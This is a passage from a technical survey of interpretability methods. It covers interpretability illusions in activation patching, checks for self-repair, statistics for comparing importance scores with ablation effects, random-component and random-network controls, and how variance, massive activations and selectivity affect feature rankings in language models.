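1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the source run and (1, 0, 1) in the run to be patched.
2. Their projections on *v* are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from *h*₁.
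3. The patch adds 4/√2 times *v*, which is (2, 2, 0). A difference in the disconnected value has now changed the dormant one.
4. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is exactly what an input of 5 would give, although *h*₃ still holds 1. In normal use *h*₂ is always 0, so no input could produce this state.

Real MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP passes 3,072 activations into a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for the position of the names in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream, where they had good evidence that the model keeps this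 information. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference:

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly favor the right answer. The residual-stream direction shows neither problem. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

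### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They accept the algebra but see the result as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information, since activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects *h*₃, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. The connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect. But this result depends on the vector's length. They say that rescaling it to unit length would make the loss larger, when it actually restores the full effect, giving an output of 5. However, the illusory direction also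 passes the rescaled test, because its connected part points the same way. The toy network has a single output and therefore only one connected direction, so the test can't distinguish the two. The test is more informative for an MLP in GPT-2 small, which has up to 768 connected dimensions.

Their objections to the experiments vary in strength. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. But accuracy can miss a real contribution, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test prompts used new names and templates.

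In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare patching learned directions with patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first-order approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If one MLP direction accounts for 46.7% and the whole MLP for −8%, the rest of the MLP must contribute about −55%. DAS usually favors larger effects, so it tends to pick directions whose effect the rest of the activation would cancel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess effect disappeared.

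They also mapped six models and found 4,630 places where patching the whole activation had no effect reliably above zero. DAS directions had an effect at 4,300 of them. Such a direction may be useful for controlling a model, but its effect is not evidence that the model normally uses that place. The newer results support Makelov and colleagues' caution on that point.

The comparison cannot identify the right direction by itself. The illusory direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, and the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues defend has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). It is still unclear what further evidence would show that the model uses a given direction.

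This problem can also arise with SAE features, since patching one feature usually moves the activation along a single direction. The risk is probably lower than with DAS, because standard SAE training doesn't optimize features for their effect on the model's answer.

### Checks for each error

Comparing each component's direct effect with its measured total effect can reveal self-repair. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests backup or erasure. A small direct effect with a large total effect is normal for a component that works through later ones, such as the heads that influence where the name movers attend, so the direct effect can't replace ablation as the reference.

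Paired ablations can separate backup from erasure. In the example from the start of this section, the contribution left after each removal would be:

| Removed | Backup | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| The head | 1.4 | 0 |
| The later component | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the head alone lowers the logit by 0.6 in both columns. Removing the later component alone changes nothing if it is a backup and raises the logit by 1.4 if it is an eraser. With a backup, removing both lowers the logit by 2.0, far more than the two separate effects combined.

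GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing them all on 100 prompts would take about a million forward passes. It takes less compute to ablate one head, see which later components' direct effects change, and pair the head only with those components. Testing pairs will still miss repair that is spread over many components, which is one reason to consider scores averaged over many joint ablations.

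Patching in both directions can also detect backup, just as it detects the redundant pair of heads in the previous section. Here a corrupting patch causes a loss of only 0.6, while a restoring patch recovers the full 2.0 if the backup stays inactive once the head's output returns.

An intervention can put a component in a state outside its normal range. One way to check for this is to try several replacement values and compare them with the component's activations on real prompts. If an effect appears under zero ablation but not at any natural value, the replacement itself may be causing it. Testing intermediate values also helps, because an effect that grows steadily between two natural activations is harder to attribute to an unusual state.

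A patch along a direction needs to be compared with two other patches, one that leaves out the direction's disconnected part and one that replaces the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz also repeat the whole-activation patch while patching other parts of the prompt, in case the component only has an effect in combination with them. Their full check takes at most five patched forward passes per prompt pair.

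## Running the comparison and measuring agreement

Once a researcher has a reference intervention that holds up against self-repair and unnatural activations, comparing a score with it takes six steps:

1. Fix the claim. Write down which components, prompts, effect metric and reference intervention it covers, and how much agreement would count as success.
2. Split the prompts into a discovery set, for choosing components, and a held-out set, for testing them.
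3. Compute the score for every component on the discovery set.
4. Intervene on a sample of components that includes some with low scores.
5. Compare the scores with the effects measured on the held-out set.
6. Run the same comparison on controls, such as random components.

Researchers have to state the claim before running the comparison. Four ablations, three effect metrics and two sets of prompts allow 24 comparisons, and the best of them can look good by luck. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) describes fixing the analysis plan before the main run and drafting two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

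The split guards against choosing components whose measured effects are large only by chance. Suppose 1,000 components have no effect, and their measured effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect will be about 0.3 by chance, but that component's effect will average zero on new prompts. A score computed on the same prompts as the effects can also share their noise, which makes the agreement look better than it is.

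Testing only the top-scored components can reveal false positives but not important components that the score missed. For the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small, a researcher might ablate the 200 with the highest scores and 300 drawn at random from the rest. If none of the 300 has a sizeable effect, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the rest do. That could still be more than 360 neurons, so a random sample can rule out widespread misses but not rare ones. Each of the 300 also represents about 122 neurons, so the researcher has to give it that much weight when estimating a correlation for the whole model.

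Kramár and colleagues learn about several components from each run by patching a random subset at once. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average for those that don't. If effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates that component's own effect. A statistical test gives an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024, and more runs make the limit tighter. The test is less reliable where components can compensate for one another.

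### Measures of agreement

Suppose a researcher has measured the effects of six components and computed a score for each in the same units:

| Component | True effect | Score | Rank by effect | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

**Pearson correlation** measures how close the points (score, effect) lie to a straight line. With $s_i$ for the scores, $e_i$ for the effects and bars for their means, it is

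$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(e_i - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}}$$

The high correlation here (*r* = 0.93) is due almost entirely to component A. Over the other five components, *r* = −0.87. Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every score would leave *r* at 0.93.

**Spearman correlation** is the same formula applied to the ranks, which stops one large effect from dominating. It comes to about −0.12. But every rank counts equally, so in a model with thousands of components that do almost nothing, the correlation depends mostly on how the score orders those components. It can be low even if the score puts all the important components at the top.

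**Top-k overlap** is the share of the *k* components with the largest effects that are also in the score's top *k*. The top three by effect are A, B and C, and the top three by score are A, E and F, so the overlap is 1/3. Three components picked at random would include 1.5 of the true top three on average, so the score does worse than chance. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets. Here it is 1/5.

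Ties can distort both versions. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in formal proofs. They compared the top ten heads in two of the models' circuits and got a Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke the ties by list order. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the index fell to 0.028. SAE features are prone to ties because every feature that stays off on all the prompts gets an activation score of zero.

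**Mean absolute error** is the average gap between score and effect, here 0.65. It makes sense only for scores in the same units as the effect, such as those from attribution patching. It can also be low for a useless score. If 10 of 1,000 components have an effect of 1 and the rest have none, scoring every component zero gives an error of only 0.01.

**Missed components** have effects above a chosen threshold but are not on the score's shortlist. With a threshold of 0.5 and a shortlist of three, the score misses B and C, which together have 26% of the total effect. Kramár and colleagues instead count the runs needed to find the *K* largest effects when patching in descending order of score. Finding the top three here takes six runs with this score, as many as a full sweep, compared with three for a perfect score.

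The best measure to report depends on how the scores will be used: missed components for shortlisting, overlap at the cutoff for pruning, and mean absolute error and sign agreement for claims about an effect's size. Averaging signed scores across prompts can hide a component's effects, because a component that adds 1 logit on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero.

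### Huang's test of head ablation

Mistakes in the reference measurements can ruin a comparison before any of these statistics are computed. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, so the correct next word is the fourth.

Each head in this model produces 64 numbers. The attention layer concatenates the outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by the output projection matrix, which mixes them before they enter the residual stream. Removing one head therefore requires zeroing its 64 numbers before that multiplication. An existing program that Huang audited zeroed 64 entries after it, which deletes part of the combined output of all 12 heads.

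The effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap. Even an accurate score would probably have looked useless when checked against the faulty version. Huang's code now tests that the intervention zeroes all of the requested head's numbers and no others, and that switching it off restores the original output.

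Accuracy also worked poorly as the effect metric. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of the simple additions that Huang used as a control task. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and near 100% it may not change even when the model becomes much less confident. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, in nats (natural-log units), because it can show changes at both extremes.

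Huang divided 200 copying prompts in half and used one half to choose the five heads with the largest effects. On the other half, ablating these heads one at a time lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which corresponds to cutting the right word's probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. Their average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, and none of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412. If *k* of *B* control sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is

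$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

which gives 0.001 for both kinds of control. The controls took no additional runs, because Huang had already measured every head.

It is less clear whether these heads matter specifically to copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 nats, and random sets of heads matched it often enough to give p = 0.078. In a larger, preplanned run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The DistilGPT2 heads passed the same test with p = 0.001.

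Four of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first two layers, where zero ablation could easily disrupt many tasks. Addition is also a weak control for a model that can't add, since a drop in the correct answer's log-probability is little evidence of a lost ability. A task the model performs well, combined with mean or resample ablation, would be a better test of specificity.

### Variation across prompts and settings

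Huang's ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves of the data (Spearman 0.974). This correlation is worth computing before judging any score, because if the reference effects from two sets of prompts correlate at only 0.6, a score that correlates at 0.6 with one of them does as well as repeating the experiment.

The measured effects of smaller parts of a model can be less stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across pairs of about half its mean. For gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompt pairs gives a standard error of 5% of the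 mean. This is enough to tell large effects from small ones, but two connections whose effects differ by 2% can still be ranked in the wrong order.

Such small changes in score can add or remove a connection from a circuit, because only connections above a cutoff are included. Méloux and colleagues tested this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between two inputs. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of the prompts, with repeats allowed) and found a circuit from each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average rose to 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

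The index varied widely around these averages. It was 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about comparing years, and a perfect 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement, where the circuit appears to have consisted of a single connection. New datasets also gave steadier circuits than resampling one dataset, which is odd because both are meant to imitate drawing fresh prompts. The bootstrap figure may therefore overstate the instability.

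Changing the method had a larger effect. For the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven versions of the method with a median circuit. The circuit from one version, which differed in how it averaged over prompts and what it patched in, had an index of only 0.086 with the median circuit, although both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The lowest index on the name task was 0.071, but this instability matters less because the circuits disagreed with the full model on around 70% of prompts and so didn't reproduce the behaviour.

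Mahale's results also point to settings rather than prompts as the main problem. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings on the name task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Part of this is due to size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and the smallest can't overlap with the largest by more than 0.1%. Mahale therefore converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly uses. Two settings gave different statements 73% of the time. Using the same effect metric throughout lowered this to 59%, while using the same sample of prompts barely changed it.

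Different circuits may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Mahale reports the opposite for the name task, where circuits from different settings showed almost no agreement in function beyond chance. The two studies used different tasks and varied different things, so both may be right. Low overlap between two rankings is therefore a reason to compare measured effects, but doesn't by itself show that either ranking is wrong.

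### Random components as controls

A large effect means little if random components have the same effect, and checking this takes more than one random draw. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested scores that rank the heads of a vision-language model by how strongly they attend to the relevant part of an image. In one test, they forced the top 100 heads to attend to a chosen region and measured how far the model's answer followed. Random sets of 100 heads from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 sets chosen by attention did significantly better than its random sets. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used a single random set for comparison, which could have made the same heads look very effective or worse than random, depending on the draw.

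In another test, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads from attending to the image. Blocking the heads picked by the two best versions of the score lowered the right answer's probability by 0.116 and 0.126, compared with almost exactly zero on average for 250 random sets. Sets picked to cause general damage, such as whole layers, lowered it by at most 0.025. For the 100 heads that attended most to images overall, the drop was −0.002, so the effect didn't come simply from attending to images.

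Random controls need to be comparable with the chosen components in other ways. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) studies SAE features that are active on 14–31% of tokens, while the dictionary's median feature is active on less than 0.5%. Features drawn at random would rarely be active, so the paper matches its random sets to the studied features on firing rate and activation size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature with five others of similar activation size at the same positions. The single-token features had larger effects than their controls even in the quarter with the smallest activations, so activation size can't be the whole explanation.

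Matching controls on activation size can show whether a score adds anything beyond activation size, but it can't test activation size itself as a score, because the controls score just as high as the components under test. The same applies to matching on layer. If later layers have both higher scores and larger effects, a score that only separates early layers from late ones will correlate with the effects across the whole model. Shuffling the scores within each layer and recomputing the correlation shows how much of it comes from layer differences alone. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) makes a similar point about whole circuits, where the choice of random circuits determines how hard the test is to pass.

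### Random networks as controls

The other kind of control replaces the model instead of the components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from Méloux's group, is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social reasoning in a dead fish. It proposes running the same analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights, then comparing statistics such as the correlation between scores and intervention effects. If random networks often do as well as the trained one, the result is not evidence of anything the model learned.

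The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Much of the information was already in the words and remained after they passed through random layers.

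*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with SAEs. In many settings, SAEs scored about as well on random transformers as on trained ones, both on reconstructing activations and on how well automatic explanations fit their features. High scores on these measures therefore can't show that a feature matters to anything the model has learned to do.

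The random-network control suits some claims about importance scores better than others. Ablating part of a random network still changes its output, and a gradient can predict that change accurately because the approximation doesn't depend on training. A correlation of 0.9 in both the trained and the random network would therefore not undermine the score's accuracy, but it would count against a claim that the high-scoring components form a learned mechanism. The control is better suited to activation variance, because a researcher who believes that training makes variable components important should expect a stronger correlation in the trained network than in random ones.

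The test requires no new training, and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048. Each network still needs its own scores and interventions, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests versions that need less compute, such as randomising the weights of a single block. The rest of the model stays trained, so this tests whether the result depends on what that block has learned.

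## Testing scores based on activation variance, size and sparsity

Activation statistics are computed without the effect metric, so whether they agree with an ablation depends on how much the output's sensitivity varies across components.

### When variance can predict an effect

In the first section's derivation, the slope $g_i$ of the effect metric *M* was the same on every prompt. In a real model it varies, and to first order the mean squared effect of mean ablation is

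$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i^2] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i^2]\,\mathrm{Var}[a_i] + \mathrm{Cov}\left(g_i^2,\,(a_i-\mu_i)^2\right)$$

When each component's slope is constant, the covariance is zero, but ranking by variance can still put components in the wrong order if their slopes differ in size. A component with variance 100 and slope 0.01 has a mean squared effect of 0.01² × 100 = 0.01. A component with variance 1 and slope 1 has a mean squared effect of 1, which is 100 times larger.

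The covariance matters most for components that are rarely active. Suppose an SAE feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and *M* has slope 1 with respect to the feature where it is active and slope 0 elsewhere. The activation's variance is 0.99 and the mean squared slope is 0.01, so their product is about 0.01. The true mean squared effect is 0.98, much larger than the product, because the model is sensitive to the feature exactly when it is active.

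If the output changes with a component's activation at the same constant slope on every prompt, the signed effects of mean ablation average to zero across prompts, regardless of the activation's variance. A variance score should therefore be compared with the mean squared or mean absolute per-prompt effect.

Variance also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In GPT-2 small, doubling the weights that produce a head's 64 numbers and halving the head's output weights doesn't change the ablation effects or the model's output on any input, but it quadruples the variance of those numbers.

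### Variance with and without the weights

For the input to a single MLP neuron, the model's weights give the slope directly. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, used this to rank everything that feeds into a neuron. With *w* for the target neuron's input weights and $u_s$ for the output vector of an earlier neuron, or of one dimension of an attention layer's output, the score is

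$$R_s = (w \cdot u_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat c_s]$$

where $w \cdot u_s$ is the slope and $\hat c_s$ is the activation after layer normalisation.

The score was tested by keeping a neuron's top-ranked inputs, replacing the rest with their means, and checking whether the result still predicted when the neuron was active. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the top 5% of inputs gave an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers of four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

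Ranking by variance alone did much worse in all five models. Ranking by weights alone came close to the full score in three of the GPT-2 models. Adding variance visibly improved the ranking in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen, which Knittel and Pfister attribute to larger differences in variance between those models' components.

Part of variance's disadvantage comes from the test's design, because variance gives one ranking for all target neurons while the weights give a separate one for each. But a variance score for a behaviour has the same limitation, since it can't distinguish one behaviour from another. The test is also easier than most, because it measures only direct contributions to one neuron and holds the normalisation scale fixed. An effect on the model's final output passes through many later layers, so finding its slope requires computing a gradient.

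### High-variance directions in GPT-2

The formula importance = variance × sensitivity comes from *Variance Is Not Importance*, by Samuel Salfati of the compression company fraQtl. He projected GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3–8 onto its top principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. He measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

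| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

A projection can evidently keep 95% of the variance and still ruin the model. This is weaker evidence about how to rank single directions, because the projection removes 760 of them at once, and many directions with small individual effects could together do this much damage.

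Salfati's other evidence is weaker. In Mistral 7B, he compared the top 128 principal components with the 128 directions in block 15 that best predict the output of the last block. He found an overlap of 4% and described the two sets as 96% uncorrelated. But two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3% on average (128/4,096), so most of that 96% reflects how small the subspaces are. He also found the predictive directions with canonical correlation analysis, which rescales all directions to equal variance, so there was little reason to expect it to pick high-variance ones.

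He also added noise along each of GPT-2's 768 principal components and found roughly the same average sensitivity for all of them. By his own formula, equal sensitivity would make importance proportional to variance, so variance would rank the directions correctly. He concludes instead that importance is spread broadly. The noise was only 1% of the activation's length, so the result may not hold when a projection removes a direction entirely. The 95% figure may also be misleading, because a few extreme activations can account for most of a model's variance.

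### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few tokens, often including the first. Early MLPs write these values, which turn the tokens into attention sinks that later heads attend to largely regardless of content.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the middle layers of ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, and 97% in GPT-2. Most of the variance that Salfati kept may therefore have come from this one direction.

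Researchers often judge an SAE by the share of variance it explains, and PC1 distorts this measure too. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside PC1}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

This ratio is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

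PC1 also distorted their importance rankings, even though these came from ablation. They trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points, and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. Features from two runs counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Four other models gave similar results.

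This happens because an SAE can represent PC1 in many ways. Suppose the activation along PC1 is 10. A single feature pointing along PC1 can represent it, but so can two features that point mostly sideways in opposite directions, each with a cosine of 0.2 to PC1. If both have an activation of 25, each contributes 5 along PC1 and their sideways parts cancel. The SAEs in this experiment limit only the number of active features, so training does not strongly favor the single feature.

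Removing both sideways features leaves a squared error of 10² = 100. Removing one leaves a squared error of 625, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's sideways part. Each feature alone therefore looks far more important than the pair. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 features, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models.

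These ablations correctly measure the effect of removing one feature from one SAE, but they are poor evidence about what the model relies on, because another SAE trained on the same activations gives a different top 50. A score based on size or variance could agree well with the ablation ranking because these features need large activations, and both would then reflect the same artefact.

Other ways of ranking the features mostly had the same problem. The table shows the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run, before and after the repair described below.

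| Ranking method | GPT-2 | GPT-2, repaired | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-1.4B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 5.5% | 73.0% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Mean ablation | 4.0% | 71.5% | 2.0% | 92.0% |
| Resampling at every token | 4.0% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Resampling only where the feature is active | 83.0% | 85.0% | 27.5% | 95.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 12.5% | 83.5% | 6.0% | 89.5% |

The repair is to subtract PC1 from the activations before training the SAE, then add it back to the SAE's output. In the most affected models, the repaired SAEs also did up to 44% less damage when Delisle and Tan inserted them into the model.

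For an existing SAE, they suggest ranking only features whose squared cosine with PC1 is below 0.01. This excluded 0.7–3.9% of features, depending on the model, and raised the recurrence of GPT-2's top 50 to 77.5%. The average ablation effect of that top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, so the excluded features had accounted for most of the apparent importance.

The new rankings were also more useful for changing behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and patched them to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the PC1 features raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

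Some models and SAEs don't need the repair. In two Gemma models, where PC1 held 70% and 78% of the variance, about 90% of the top 50 features recurred anyway. SAEs trained with a penalty on activation size had recurrence rates of 95–100% in all eight models tested. Dropping the first token from the data reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Measuring PC1's share takes little compute, so it makes sense to do it before ranking anything by variance or by SAE feature ablation.

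### Activation size

Activation size can be a good importance score when the effect metric counts any change in the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of SAE features in Pythia-410M, each removing one feature in one context. The feature's activation size had a Spearman correlation of 0.896 with the KL divergence between the original and ablated outputs. A prediction that also used the output's sensitivity to the feature's direction reached 0.997.

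For small changes, KL divergence is approximately ½*s*δ², where δ is the size of the change and *s* is the output's sensitivity in that direction. Ranking changes by size therefore also ranks them by KL divergence if *s* doesn't vary much. The 303 cases also include the same features at different strengths, which makes the task easier than ranking different features.

A feature's effect on one particular answer is harder to predict from size. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this removal changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. They chose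 the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Selective and rarely active components

A component is selective if it responds strongly to one kind of input and weakly to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored the units of image classifiers with

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

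where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all other classes. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the loss on test images. The Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small photographs, so the most selective units in the second network tended to matter least.

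Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), measuring the accuracy loss for each class separately. One unit in their scene classifier responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. With 365 equally common classes, a drop of 23 percentage points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

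Removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. The worst of 365 classes will show some damage by chance, but the damaged classes also matched what the units responded to. For example, removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. Selectivity can therefore predict which classes a unit matters for, even when it fails as a score for overall performance.

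Averaging over all prompts can also hide the importance of SAE features that are rarely active. A feature that shifts the logit difference by 5 on one prompt in 1,000 has an average effect of 0.005, while one that shifts it by 0.05 on every prompt has an average effect ten times larger. A score based on how often a feature is active may predict the average effect but miss features that have a large effect on a few prompts. If those prompts are of interest, such as rare dangerous requests, the ablation has to use prompts on which the feature is active.

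Redundancy between units complicates these single-unit results. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), these experiments showed that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it can make them worse. However, a trained network may still rely on its selective units even if it could have learned the task without them.

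Recent tests on language models also gave mixed results. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to the roles words play in a sentence. Removing the neurons for time expressions lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on that role by 2.4–4.9%. Removing the neurons for agents, the people or things that act, raised the agent score by 14.4% in a medium-sized model. These figures come from single runs, and the models were trained further after the ablation, so they could have compensated for the missing neurons.

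The neurons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) show much clearer selectivity. Ablating neurons chosen for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, averaged over six models. But these neurons were chosen using attribution patching, so the result doesn't show that choosing neurons by their selective activity would have found them.

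Noise in the causal measurements may explain some of the poor results for single neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranks neurons by their causal importance for reasoning on each half of a dataset. The two rankings correlated at only 0.059 for single neurons, but at 0.781 for groups of 100. If the noise in the two halves is independent, even a perfect score would correlate at only about √0.059 = 0.24 with the single-neuron ranking from one half.

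### Scores for what a component encodes

Researchers also choose components by how well their activations predict a property of the input or output, using a correlation, the difference between two groups' mean activations, or a probe. These methods give the same score to two features that always have the same activation, even if later layers use only one of them and removing the other has no effect. Guo, Li and Chen prove a general version of this for any score computed only from the activations and outputs on natural prompts. Such data don't determine how the model responds when an intervention moves its activations in a direction in which they don't normally vary.

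Guo, Li and Chen compared these scores with interventions on SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. When an ablation had a nonzero effect, probes correctly predicted its sign in 17–35% of cases, while a gradient-based prediction was correct in 91–97%. The probes scored below 50% partly because they read only the last token, and Guo, Li and Chen counted a prediction of no change as wrong. In three of the four models, the probes predicted a zero or negligible effect for about 30–37% of the selected features, but the gradient estimates for those features were not negligible. Most of those features were never active at the last token.

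The choice of score also affected which features were found. In every combination of model and task, ablating sets of up to ten features had larger effects on held-out prompts when the features were chosen by gradient than when they were chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes.

Another common score measures how closely an SAE feature's direction matches a known one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this score in a toy network whose true features were known. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when the true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. The same was true of 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 1 of 7 in a published SAE for GPT-2.

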